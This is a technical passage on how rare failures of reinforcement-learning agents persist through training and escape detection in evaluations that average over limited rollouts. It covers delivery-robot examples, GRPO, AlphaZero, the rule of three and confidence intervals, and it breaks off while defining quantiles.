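The same problem arises in safe reinforcement learning, with costs in place of rewards. A common approach assigns a cost to unsafe behaviour and requires the average cost per episode not to exceed a limit. Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, warn that such a limit may fail to control the probability of rare episodes with very high costs. If the limit is 1, for example, a policy with a cost of exactly 1 in every episode satisfies it, and so does a policy with a cost of 100 in one episode out of 100 and zero in the rest.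 Lu and Yi instead study a limit on the probability that an episode's total cost exceeds a chosen threshold. This constraint is harder to work with because whether an episode exceeds the threshold depends on everything that happened in it, whereas the average cost is a sum over states, like the shortfall in the lemma. Their method therefore tracks how much of the allowed cost remains at each step.

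Limiting an average cost can also limit the probability of failure if the designer chooses the cost carefully. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows how to keep the probability of entering an unsafe state to at most δ (delta) in episodes of T + 1 states. It assigns a cost of 1 − δ/(T + 1) to each unsafe state and −δ/(T + 1) to each safe one, so the total cost of an episode is the number of unsafe states minus δ. If the average total is at most zero, the agent passes through at most δ unsafe states per episode on average, so the probability that an episode contains one is also at most δ. The guarantee is slightly looser with discounting.

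A limit on average cost also limits the probability of failure, but the converse does not hold. A robot that falls in one episode out of 2,000 and then lies on the floor for 20 steps averages 0.01 unsafe states per episode. With δ = 0.001, it would exceed the limit on average cost, even though its probability of failure is only 0.0005. So there is no real conflict with Lu and Yi. An average is much more informative about failure when every failure adds at least a fixed amount to it than when costs can vary widely.

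### When the maximum is exact, or close enough

If a policy's expected return is exactly maximal, every term in the lemma is zero, so the policy makes no mistakes in the states it reaches. It may still choose wrong actions in states it never reaches. Dann and colleagues therefore call a policy "optimal" only if it acts correctly in every state, and note that other policies can earn the same return.

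A score very close to the maximum sometimes gives nearly the same assurance as the maximum itself. Suppose the policy always takes the same action in a given state, every state it reaches comes up at least 0.01 times per episode on average, and every possible mistake loses at least 0.1 of expected return each time it is made. A mistake in even one of these states then lowers the policy's expected return by at least 0.001. If the expected return is only 0.0005 below the maximum, the policy makes no mistakes in the states it reaches. Premise 4 fails in this kind of environment, apart from unvisited states.

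The argument depends on the smallest expected number of visits to any state the policy reaches and on the smallest positive gap, which *Q-Learning with Fine-Grained Gap-Dependent Regret* (2025) calls the *minimum gap*. In larger tasks, their product quickly becomes too small to be useful. If an opponent chooses at random among 20 replies on each of ten turns, some sequences of replies come up about once in 10 trillion games. With a minimum gap of 0.1, the shortfall would have to be below about 10⁻¹⁴ to rule out a mistake at the end of one of these sequences. The threshold also disappears if the policy is random, because it can then take a bad action with arbitrarily small probability.

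### Heavier penalties for failure

The delivery robot's failure may barely affect the average return only because the reward function gives it so little weight. A designer could make the return for a failed delivery −L instead of 0, with L as large as the damage warrants. The expected return becomes 1 − (1 + L)/2000, so a large enough penalty will lower it noticeably. However, the penalty also makes returns vary more from one delivery to the next, which makes their average harder to estimate.

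| Return for a failed delivery | Expected return | Standard deviation of the return | Deliveries needed for a standard error of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9995 | 0.022 | 5 |
| −99 | 0.95 | 2.2 | 50,000 |
| −1,999 | 0 | 45 | 20 million |

The standard error is the typical distance between the estimated return and the true one, and equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of deliveries. With a penalty of 1,999, the agent's expected return is 0, the same as that of an agent that never attempts a delivery, but it takes 20 million deliveries to estimate this with a standard error of about 0.01.

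The last column assumes that the evaluator wants the same absolute precision in every row, though a shortfall of 1 needs much less precision than a shortfall of 0.0005. If the evaluator instead wants a standard error of 10% of the shortfall, the test takes about 200,000 deliveries, whatever the penalty. This is because multiplying the reward lost in a failure by some factor multiplies both the shortfall and the standard deviation by that factor, so the standard deviation is about 45 times the shortfall in every row. A heavier penalty lowers the true average, but it does not make the failure occur more often in testing. If none of the tested deliveries involves a broken lift, the estimated average is 1 in all three rows.

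Uesato and colleagues give an example with realistic stakes. A company decides that one accident caused by its self-driving car outweighs the benefit of 100 million miles without an accident. If the car causes more than one accident per 100 million miles on average, its expected return is negative and the company would do better to keep it off the road. The reward is correct, and a car that is too dangerous has a clearly bad expected return. But the company would have to drive the car at least 100 million miles to be reasonably confident that it is safe enough.

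## Why training leaves rare mistakes in place

A training algorithm might keep improving the delivery robot's agent until it takes the ramp whenever the lift is out of order. Whether this happens depends on how often the agent encounters the broken lift during training and how much it learns each time.

### The learning signal from a rare state

Many reinforcement learning algorithms adjust a neural-network policy by *gradient ascent*. They estimate how the expected return would change with each of the network's parameters (the adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour), then move every parameter slightly in the direction that raises the return. Berseth (2025), in *Is Exploration or Optimization the Problem for Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, writes the gradient as

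$$\nabla_\theta J(\pi_\theta) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s \sim d^{\pi_\theta},\; a \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, Q^{\pi_\theta}(s,a)\right]$$

Here θ (theta) stands for the policy's parameters. The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the direction that makes action a more likely in state s, and it is weighted by the action's value. The states come from the policy's own visitation distribution, as in the performance difference lemma, so a mistake in a rarely visited state lowers expected reward only slightly, and training is slow to correct it for the same reason.

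Suppose the robot's policy has one parameter just for the broken lift, the log-odds of taking the ramp instead of the stairs. If the agent takes the ramp with probability p, this parameter's gradient is

$$n^\pi(s) \times p(1-p) \times \Delta$$

If the lift is out of order in one delivery out of 2,000, the gap is 1, and p = 0.5, then the gradient is 0.000125. The gradient is 1,000 times as large in the building where the lift is broken half the time.

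The gradient also contains the factor p(1 − p), which is small when the agent rarely tries the ramp. An agent that tries the ramp on 1% of its encounters with the broken lift does so once in 200,000 deliveries. If it always takes the stairs, the gradient is zero, and this kind of training will never correct the mistake.

In batches of 512 episodes, the agent encounters the broken lift about once every four batches. When it does, the other 511 deliveries in that batch also change the network. A real network uses the same parameters in many states, so these changes may undo the correction before the agent encounters the broken lift again.

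Training also slows down as it succeeds. Let q = 1 − p be the probability of a mistake, and let α (alpha) be the size of each training step. Once q is small, it falls by roughly $\alpha\, n^\pi(s)\, \Delta\, q^2$ per episode, so after t episodes

$$q \approx \frac{1}{\alpha\, n^\pi(s)\, \Delta\, t}$$

Halving the probability of a mistake takes twice as much training in total, and a state that is 1,000 times as rare needs 1,000 times as many episodes to reach the same probability of a mistake. This idealised calculation assumes one parameter per state and no noise, but even then, the probability never reaches zero.

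### When every rollout in a group succeeds

For language models the signal can vanish altogether. Developers often train these models on maths problems with a method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes several answers to the same problem, a program checks them, and each answer earns a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Each rollout's *advantage* is its reward minus the group's average reward, usually divided by the standard deviation of the rewards in the group:

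$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma + \epsilon}$$

The small constant ε (epsilon) prevents division by zero. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If every answer is right, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero. *ExTra* (2026) proves that the rewards then contribute nothing to the gradient, leaving only the optional penalty for moving away from a reference model.

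For the robot that drops its parcel at random in one delivery out of 2,000, only about 0.8% of groups of 16 rollouts contain a failure, so more than 99% of groups have no effect on training. The robot that always takes the stairs gets no training signal at all. All the rollouts in a group start from the same situation, so all 16 fail when the lift is broken and all 16 succeed when it works.

Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, note that the size of the gradient scales with the standard deviation of the reward, which is √(p(1 − p)) for a problem that the model solves with probability p. The standard deviation is 0.5 when p is 0.5 and 0.022 when p is 0.9995. The relative difference is larger within groups of 16 attempts, because most groups at p = 0.9995 contain no failures and so have a standard deviation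 of zero. The average standard deviation within a group is about 0.48 when p is 0.5 and 0.002 when p is 0.9995.

*Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that the share of all-correct groups grows as the policy improves, so each batch contains fewer useful rollouts and the gradient becomes noisier. *Selective Rollout* (2026) describes two remedies: DAPO, which discards groups with identical rewards and draws new problems to refill the batch, and GRESO, which tries to predict such groups before using any computation on them. Both save effort, but neither helps the model learn from a problem it nearly always solves. *EP-GRPO* (2026) covers RL-ZVP, which does assign non-zero advantages in these groups, based on how uncertain the model was about each token.

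Much of this work focuses more on problems the model never solves. *Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training* (2026) calls all-wrong groups the most common case, and *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.86 between the share of all-wrong problems and relative test performance. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the missing signal as a natural curriculum, since training concentrates on problems at the edge of the model's ability. This concentration is a sensible way to raise average accuracy, but it does little to remove the last failures.

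Kim and colleagues targeted those failures directly. They had a small language model answer each of 7,500 maths problems 128 times. It got 2,455 problems right every time and another 2,147 right at least 121 times. For each of the 2,147, they took one wrong answer and cut it off at a point from which the model still reached the right answer about half the time. They then trained the model to continue from there, with groups of 16.

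| Further training | Average accuracy on five maths benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 40.6% |
| All 7,500 problems | 40.9% |
| The 2,147 nearly solved problems, from the beginning | 40.7% |
| The same 2,147 problems, from partway through a wrong answer | 44.5% |
| 2,147 new problems that the model solved about half the time | 44.0% |

Ordinary training had stalled even though the nearly solved problems could still improve the model. But the benchmarks measure average accuracy on other problems, so they don't measure how many of the rare failures disappeared. The method needs a failure to start from, so it left out the 2,455 problems with no failures. If a model fails a problem once in 2,000 attempts, 128 attempts will include a failure only about 6% of the time. The method also made the model slightly more likely to abandon correct early reasoning.

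### Starting self-play from other positions

AlphaZero's training games normally start from the opening position, so some positions come up constantly and others hardly ever. In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, Neumann and Gros (2024) found that the frequency of the nth most common position in such games fell roughly as 1/n^α, with α between about 0.8 and 1. In Oware, a seed-capturing game, most of the positions encountered in training came up only once.

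Neumann and Gros used a Connect Four solver to check AlphaZero networks' estimates of who would win. The errors tended to be larger in rarer positions, even though a conventional solver needed much less time to evaluate them. This is good evidence that how often a position comes up affects what the network learns, but weaker evidence about mistakes in play, because AlphaZero searches ahead before it moves and may find the right move despite a poor first estimate.

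One remedy is to start some training games from later positions. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (Trudeau and Bowling, 2023) describes an early test of this with a program called Go-Exploit. It keeps an archive of positions from earlier games or from its searches, and starts some self-play games from a random position in the archive. Trudeau and Bowling ran four versions of Go-Exploit and standard AlphaZero 30 times each on Connect Four and on 9×9 Go. After training, the Go-Exploit versions scored 59–64% against AlphaZero in Connect Four and 64–67% in Go.

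Go-Exploit also predicted results better in games from the normal opening. In Connect Four, its average squared error was 0.151–0.170, compared with 0.196 for AlphaZero. However, games that start late are short, so Go-Exploit completed more than twice as many for the same amount of training data. Some of the improvement may come from the extra results instead of from the positions themselves. Trudeau and Bowling also found that AlphaZero with different settings could match Go-Exploit's final win rate against a reference program in Connect Four, though it learned more slowly, so the evidence that Go-Exploit learns faster is stronger than the evidence that it plays better in the end.

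Tsai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero*, studied the late stage of training, when the program already handles most archived positions well. Their method restarts games mostly from positions with high *regret*, which is the gap between the program's estimates and the actual result, averaged from that position to the end of the game. They tested it on a well-trained 9×9 Go program that won 69.3% of its games against KataGo, a strong open-source program. Further training by ordinary self-play took the win rate to 70.2%, and restarts from positions chosen uniformly at random took it to 69.2%, both within the margin of error. Restarts from high-regret positions raised it to 78.2%.

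Ordinary self-play left weaknesses in the program that training could correct. The new method reduced them but did not eliminate them. The average regret of the stored Go positions fell from 0.655 when they entered the store to 0.296 when they left it. Some of the remaining regret may not reflect mistakes, because random exploratory moves later in a game can also make a good estimate look wrong.

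### Learning from good and bad episodes

Visiting the right states more often helps only if the agent learns from them. Berseth compared the average return of learned policies with that of the best 5% of episodes from their training. He used two standard algorithms, PPO and DQN, on video games and simulated robots, with four random seeds each. The best episodes typically scored two to three times as much as the learned policy. On many tasks the difference did not shrink with more training, though it was small on HalfCheetah, an easy running task.

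A large difference can appear even when the agent has nothing left to learn. In the earlier game of pure luck, every policy averages 0.5, but its best 5% of episodes average 1. Berseth therefore included games without chance, where repeating the same actions always gives the same score, and policies still fell short of their best episodes. Random exploratory moves explain part of the difference. On a simplified version of Breakout, switching them off brought the policy close to the average of its best 5% of episodes.

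Most of these agents scored far below the maximum, so the study does not show what happens to the last few mistakes. But its results are a reason to doubt that an agent will play well reliably after it first happens to play well.

The average return may reveal little about a policy's stability. In *Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood*, Rahn, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) took 600 policies for a simulated four-legged robot, applied 1,000 different single training updates to each original policy, and measured the return after every update. Policies with similar average returns had very different tails in their distributions of returns after the updates. For many policies, up to about 10% of updates cut the return to less than half its most common value.

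In similar tests on other simulated robots, a policy that failed after a bad update usually earned reward at almost the same rate as a successful one until it made a sudden misstep and fell or got stuck. Rahn and colleagues made such failures less common by rejecting updates that worsened the low end of the distribution of returns. Ordinary training has no such check, so it may stop at a policy that one more update would break. These failures come from changes to the policy, not from rare situations, so they are only indirect evidence about mistakes like the one at the broken lift.

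### Would more training remove the mistakes?

These mistakes may be partly due to too little training, small networks or limited search. In Connect Four, Neumann and Gros found that larger networks came closer to the solver's values and that the largest approached optimal play. Search also helps, especially late in a game, when a program can examine most of the remaining possibilities even if its network is poor.

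Larger networks do not always help. In Oware and checkers, playing strength rose with network size up to a point and then fell. During training, the largest Oware network kept improving on late positions, while its estimates of opening positions improved and then got worse. Neumann and Gros suspect that training on late positions overwrote what the network had learned about early ones, but removing late positions from the training data did not solve the problem. Berseth also found that larger networks widened the performance gap between the best episodes and the learned policy.

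In small environments, mistakes can in theory fall to zero. Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a table of estimated action values, provably converges to the correct values if it keeps trying every action in every state and its step sizes shrink at a suitable rate. If the trained agent always chooses the action with the highest estimated value, it can stop making mistakes after a finite amount of training, because the estimates only have to rank an optimal action highest.

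Larger tasks have more states than any training run can visit. The agent must get most of them right by generalising from the states it has visited, and the convergence proof no longer applies. To test whether its mistakes would fall to zero, researchers could choose a set of rare states with known correct actions, such as chess endgame positions, and measure the error rate on that set as training continues. If the rate halves each time training doubles, as in the idealised calculation, enough training will make it as small as needed. If it levels off above zero, the agent needs different training data, such as games against opponents trained to exploit it, or a different way of learning.

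## What an average over a finite number of rollouts can miss

Testing can miss a rare mistake that training leaves in place. The delivery robot from earlier falls on the stairs whenever the lift is out of order, which happens in one delivery out of 2,000. In a test of 100 deliveries, it will most likely complete them all, as a perfect agent would.

### The chance of a perfect score

Let p be the probability that a rollout ends in failure. Suppose that the rollouts are independent and that test conditions match those the agent will face in use. Each rollout then succeeds with probability 1 − p, so the probability that all n succeed is

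$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-np}$$

With p = 1/2,000, about 95% of 100-rollout tests show a perfect score, and so do 61% of 1,000-rollout tests. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, the evaluator needs $(1-p)^n$ to be 0.05 or less, which gives

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

For the delivery robot, that is 5,990 rollouts. The middle columns of this table give the probability that a test shows no failure at all:

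| True failure rate | 10 rollouts | 100 rollouts | 1,000 rollouts | 10,000 rollouts | Rollouts for a 95% chance of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | almost 0 | 299 |
| 1 in 2,000 | 99.5% | 95% | 61% | 0.7% | 5,990 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% | about 30,000 |
| 1 in 110,000 | 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 91% | about 330,000 |

The last row gives the failure rate of the simulated humanoid that Uesato and colleagues trained for fewer than 300,000 episodes. A test with a good chance of observing one fall would take more episodes than the training did. An appendix to their paper mistakenly gives the chance of seeing no failure in 2/p rollouts as more than 50%. By their own formula, it is e⁻², or about 13.5%. The chance is 50% at about 0.69/p rollouts, or 1,386 for the delivery robot.

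A perfect score from the delivery robot is still a good estimate of its expected return, since 1 is only 0.0005 above the true value. Hoeffding's inequality, which Uesato and colleagues describe as the standard justification for testing on a random sample, guarantees this kind of accuracy. If returns always lie in a range of width a, then the estimate exceeds the true expected return by ε or more with probability at most δ, provided that

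$$n \ge \frac{a^2 \ln(1/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

For returns between 0 and 1, about 15,000 rollouts are enough for ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, whatever the policy. But an error of 0.01 could hide a failure rate of 1 in 100.

### What a test without failures rules out

Suppose an agent has completed n rollouts without failing. The evaluator can ask how high the failure rate could be before such a result became surprising. If "surprising" means a probability below 5%, the highest failure rate that remains plausible solves $(1-p)^n = 0.05$:

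$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

This is the *rule of three*. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it to surgeons reporting series of operations with no deaths or complications. They credited the formula to Hanley and advised using it for n above 30.

After 1,000 successful deliveries, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 0.3%. The delivery robot's true failure rate is one-sixth of that, so the test result is consistent with the defect. After five successful rollouts, the exact limit is 45%, but the rule would give 60% because the approximation is inaccurate for such a small n.

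The 95% means that if the true failure rate were above the limit, fewer than 5% of tests of this length would show no failures. It does not mean that the agent's failure rate has a 95% chance of being below the limit.

This test is demanding even for good agents. To show that an agent fails less than once in 2,000 rollouts, an evaluator needs 5,990 rollouts without a failure. An agent that fails once in 10,000 rollouts, a fifth of the allowed rate, would pass only 55% of the time. To pass 90% of the time, it would have to fail only about once in 57,000 rollouts.

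If some rollouts do fail, the *Clopper-Pearson interval* gives the corresponding limits on both sides. For k failures in n rollouts, let X be the number of failures that a fresh test of the same length would show. The interval runs from $p_L$ to $p_U$, where

$$\Pr(X \ge k \mid p_L) = \frac{\alpha}{2}, \qquad \Pr(X \le k \mid p_U) = \frac{\alpha}{2}$$

For 95% confidence, α is 0.05. The lower limit is the failure rate at which k or more failures would have a probability of only 2.5%, and the upper limit is the rate at which k or fewer would be equally unlikely. With no failures, the lower limit is 0 and the upper limit is

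$$p_U = 1 - \left(\frac{\alpha}{2}\right)^{1/n}$$

which is about 3.7/n. This is slightly higher than 3/n because the two-sided interval reserves half of its 5% for errors in the other direction.

Statisticians call the interval "exact" because it uses the binomial distribution directly and contains the true rate at least 95% of the time. The interval can still be very wide, and one failure in 1,000 rollouts gives an interval from about 1 in 39,500 to 1 in 180.

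### When the standard error is zero

Researchers more often report the mean plus or minus a multiple of its standard error. For results that are either success or failure, with an observed failure rate of $\hat{p}$, the estimated standard error is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{SE}} = \sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}}$$

If no rollout fails, $\hat{p}$ is 0 and so is the standard error. An agent that succeeds in all five of its rollouts gets a score of 1 ± 0, as if the evaluator knew its success rate exactly. Bootstrap intervals, which researchers calculate by repeatedly resampling the data, have the same defect, since every resample of a set of successes contains only successes.

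Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) examined this problem in tests of language models in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. Under the central limit theorem (CLT), the average of many independent samples is approximately normally distributed. On a 20-question test of tool use, some of the usual 95% confidence intervals had zero width and others extended past 100% accuracy. In simulated 100-question tests of models with known success rates, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time.

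That shortfall is small because the simulation drew true success rates evenly from 0 to 1, so few of the simulated models were nearly perfect. The shortfall is much larger for the delivery robot. In a test of 1,000 deliveries, the usual 95% interval contains the robot's true success rate only 39% of the time, because the other 61% of tests show no failures and give an interval of zero width.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval, another approximation that does not shrink to zero width when the observed success rate is 0 or 1, or a Bayesian interval that starts by treating all success rates as equally likely. They consider Clopper-Pearson generally too conservative. The choice among the three makes little difference if an agent has not failed. After 1,000 successes and no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.37% by Clopper-Pearson and the Bayesian method,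 and 0.38% by Wilson.

### The cost of measuring a failure rate

Finding one failure shows that a defect exists, but it gives only a rough idea of how often the agent fails. The true standard error of the estimated failure rate is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. Dividing by p gives the *relative error*:

$$\frac{\mathrm{SE}(\hat{p})}{p} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{np}}$$

For small p, the relative error is about 1/√(np), where np is the number of failures the evaluator expects to see. A relative error of 10% therefore requires about 100 failures, however rare they are. That takes about 200,000 rollouts for the delivery robot, as calculated earlier, and 11 million for an agent that fails once in 110,000 episodes. With only 1,000 rollouts, the estimate of the delivery robot's failure rate has a relative error of 141%.

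If an agent becomes ten times less likely to fail, measuring its failure rate with the same relative error takes ten times as many rollouts. Halving that error takes four times as many. Comparing two good agents also takes many rollouts, because the difference between their small failure rates is even smaller, and often neither agent will fail during the evaluation.

### Reporting practices that hide failures further

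The calculations so far assume that the evaluator tests one policy under realistic conditions and reports every result. Published evaluations often depart from this, usually for sensible reasons, and sometimes in ways that make failures harder to see.

Running only a few episodes per seed can miss rare failures. Five episodes for each of three training seeds gives 15 rollouts. If all three policies fail as often as the delivery robot, 99.3% of such tests will have no failures.

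Averaging over seeds can also hide one bad policy among several good ones. Suppose nine of ten policies never fail and the tenth fails in 5% of episodes. The average success rate is 99.5%, but the tenth policy fails ten times as often as the average of 0.5%.

Averaging over tasks can also mislead, because scores on different tasks may have very different ranges. Agarwal and colleagues found that two algorithms scored more than 50 times the average human level on the Atari game James Bond. In a benchmark of 55 games, an agent that scored 50 times human level on one game and 0 on the other 54 would average 91% of human level. The median isn't distorted by one extreme score, but it doesn't change if scores on nearly half of the tasks fall to zero.

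Reporting only the checkpoint (saved version of the policy) that scored highest selects partly for luck. If a researcher tests 20 checkpoints on 100 episodes each, and every checkpoint fails in 2% of episodes, there is a 94% chance that at least one gets a perfect score, assuming the results are independent. The researcher can correct for this by testing the chosen checkpoint again on fresh episodes and reporting only those results. Using the last checkpoint instead does not reliably give a safe policy, since Uesato and colleagues found that failure rates did not fall steadily over training.

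Researchers often smooth results over training, which can hide brief collapses. *Stackelberg Coupling of Online Representation Learning and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) plots learning curves with a rolling mean over 50 timesteps and bases each seed's final score on the mean return over the last 10% of training. If a policy collapses briefly and recovers, the curve shows only a shallow dip and the final score drops only slightly.

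The choice of starting states can matter more than the number of rollouts. If the policy and the environment are both deterministic and every episode starts from the same state, a thousand rollouts all repeat the same episode. An evaluator might instead pick 20 starting states at random and run 500 rollouts from each. For the delivery robot, there is a 99% chance that none of the 20 states includes a broken lift, in which case the 10,000 rollouts will show no failures.

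Evaluators also commonly switch off exploration noise, so the agent always takes the action its policy ranks highest. This roughly halved the failure rate in the driving experiments of Uesato and colleagues. It is the right choice if the deployed agent will also act without noise. But if the deployed agent samples its actions from the policy's probabilities, as language models usually do, a test without noise measures a different and possibly safer policy. Noise also takes the agent into states it would otherwise avoid, so a test without it covers fewer states.

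### The interquartile mean

Many deep reinforcement learning papers now report the *interquartile mean*, which Agarwal and colleagues recommended. To compute it, researchers pool the scores of all training runs on all tasks, discard the lowest 25% and the highest 25%, and average the rest. Suppose eight training runs produce six policies that always succeed and two that always fail. The ordinary mean is 0.75, but the interquartile mean is 1 because it discards both failed policies.

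With very few runs, the method gives the extreme scores less weight instead of removing them. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) gives the formula for three seeds with returns R₁ < R₂ < R₃:

$$\mathrm{IQM} = \frac{0.25R_1 + R_2 + 0.25R_3}{1.5}$$

With three seeds, the interquartile mean gives the worst seed a weight of one sixth, compared with one third in the ordinary mean. If one seed scores 0 and the other two score 1, the ordinary mean is 0.67 and the interquartile mean is 0.83.

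Agarwal and colleagues proposed the interquartile mean for comparing training algorithms when researchers can do only a few runs per task. One exceptional run can distort the mean, and researchers need many runs to detect an improvement reliably with the median. The interquartile mean resists outliers and has much narrower confidence intervals than the median, so researchers can detect the same improvement with far fewer runs. The interquartile mean also falls sharply if nearly half of the scores are zero.

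*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) uses it for similar reasons, noting that outliers can inflate the mean and overstate an agent's typical performance. The paper tests agents on modified versions of their games and first averages the scores within each game, so that games with more variants do not dominate. A sharp drop in score on one variant may therefore be averaged with better results before trimming.

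Typical performance is reasonable to measure when choosing an algorithm, because if one run out of ten goes badly, the researcher can often discard that policy and train another. But for someone who wants to know how a particular policy will fail, the worst quarter of the scores is the most relevant part of the data. Each run's score is also already an average over episodes. The delivery robot's run would score about 0.9995, so its rare failures would be almost invisible even if no one trimmed any runs.

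The interquartile mean does what its designers intended, but a high value is not evidence that bad runs or bad episodes are rare. The designers recommend also publishing the results of every run and plotting the full distribution of scores.

### How far a self-driving car would have to drive

The best-known calculation of this kind is in *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation report on how many miles self-driving cars would have to cover to demonstrate their safety by test-driving alone. In 2013, road crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. The report treats each mile as an independent trial and uses the zero-failure formula above, with p = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸. To show with 95% confidence that its fatality rate was no higher than this, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night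 at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

They also calculated the distance needed to estimate the rate to within 20%, and to show that a fleet was safer than human drivers if its true rate was 20% lower:

| Aim of the test, at 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show that the rate is no higher than this, if none occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
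| Estimate the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Show an improvement on human drivers, if the true rate is 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The second row follows from the relative error. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side, so a margin of 20% requires (1.96/0.2)², or about 96, deaths. The third row gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. With about 5 billion miles instead of 11 billion, the test would have only a 50% chance of detecting a true improvement of 20%. If the true improvement were 5%, an 80% chance of detecting it would require 215 billion miles.

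For comparison, Google's test fleet drove about 1.3 million miles autonomously from 2009 to 2015 and was in 11 crashes, none fatal. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not "drive their way to safety" and would need other evidence, such as simulation and tests of chosen scenarios. They considered even their own figures optimistic, because they treated the human fatality rate as known and fixed, though it had fallen from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994.

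*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objected that RAND and two car-industry models had used a normal approximation, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The objection does not affect the figure of 275 million miles, which comes from the exact formula, and it matters little for the figures of 8.8 and 11 billion miles, which both involve nearly 100 deaths. But for very safe cars, the approximation underestimates the miles needed. For a fleet with a fatality rate 90% below that of human drivers, RAND's formula gives about 70 million miles, in which such a fleet would have only 0.08 deaths on average. That is too few miles, because even a fleet with no deaths needs 275 million to show that it is safer than human drivers.

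### Running more rollouts

Because computers are fast, an evaluator can often simply run more rollouts. A program can play 6,000 games of noughts and crosses in moments, and 200,000 games are also manageable. Uesato and colleagues ran eight million humanoid episodes in 231 CPU-days, which a cluster of 231 processors could finish in about a day. Plain Monte Carlo evaluation works well when the simulator is this fast, recognises failures automatically and reproduces the conditions of use, and when the failure rate that matters is not too low. An evaluator then has little excuse for stopping at 100 rollouts.

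Rollouts on physical robots or with human participants cost far more than simulated ones. The results also apply only to the policy tested. If the developer keeps training it, even one update may make it perform much worse, as Rahn and colleagues found with simulated robots, so strictly speaking the evaluator should start counting rollouts again from zero.

More rollouts also help less if they tend to fail together. Suppose the delivery robot makes 200 deliveries a day and the lift, when it breaks, stays broken all day. If the lift is out of order on one day in 2,000, the long-run failure rate is still one delivery in 2,000. An evaluator who tests the robot for 30 days sees 6,000 deliveries but has only 30 independent chances to find the lift broken. The chance of seeing no failure is therefore 98.5%, compared with 5% if all 6,000 deliveries were independent.

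Statisticians have a correction for groups of related trials, the *clustered* standard error, which Bowyer and colleagues give as

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \sqrt{\mathrm{SE}^2 + \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{t}\sum_{i \ne j}(y_{i,t}-\bar{y})(y_{j,t}-\bar{y})}$$

Here $y_{i,t}$ is 1 if trial i in group t succeeds and 0 if it fails, and ȳ is the overall success rate. If trials in the same group tend to succeed or fail together, the second term is positive and the standard error grows. But if every trial succeeds, every difference from the average is zero, and so is the corrected standard error. The correction therefore doesn't help an evaluator who has seen no failures. That evaluator would do better to apply the rule of three to the 30 days, which gives an upper bound of about 10% on the share of days with a failure, than to the 6,000 deliveries, which would give an upper bound of 0.05% on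 the failure rate.

The same problem arises when an AI agent attempts a fixed set of tasks many times. MLE-bench, for example, tests machine-learning skills with 75 tasks. An agent that succeeded on all 100 attempts at each task would have 7,500 successes, but it might still fail every time on up to 4% of similar tasks. More attempts at the same 75 tasks would not lower that limit.

Unrepresentative rollouts set a limit of their own. Suppose that a fraction u of real episodes involve conditions that the simulator lacks, and that the agent fails in a fraction $p_{\text{sim}}$ of simulated episodes. If the simulator is accurate for everything else, the real failure rate could be as high as

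$$(1-u)\,p_{\text{sim}} + u$$

Running more simulations improves the estimate of $p_{\text{sim}}$ but does not change u. If the simulated lift never breaks, the delivery robot can complete a billion simulated deliveries without a failure, and it will still fall once in every 2,000 real ones.

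## Statistics that show what the mean hides

Three delivery robots can have the same expected return, 0.9995, and still behave very differently. The first is the robot from the earlier sections, which earns 1 for each delivery except the one in 2,000 when it falls on the stairs and earns 0. The second never fails but always arrives slightly late, so it earns 0.9995 every time. The third earns 1 except in one delivery out of 200,000, when it knocks someone down the stairs, which its designers score as −99. Few people would consider these robots equally good, and other statistics calculated from the same returns can distinguish them, though each statistic misses some differences.

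### Failure rates and quantiles

The *failure rate* is the probability that an episode's return R is at or below some threshold c:

$$F(c) = \Pr(R \le c)$$

With c = 0, the failure rates are 1 in 2,000 for the first robot, zero for the second and 1 in 200,000 for the third. On this measure the third robot is 100 times better than the first, because a failure rate counts a lost parcel and an injured person alike. The failure rate also depends on the threshold c, and if c were 0.9995, the second robot would fail every time.

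A *quantile* starts from a share of episodes instead of a threshold. For a share β (beta), it is the lowest return x such that at least that share of episodes earns x or less:

$$Q_\beta(R) = \min\{x : \Pr(R \le x) \ge \beta\}$$

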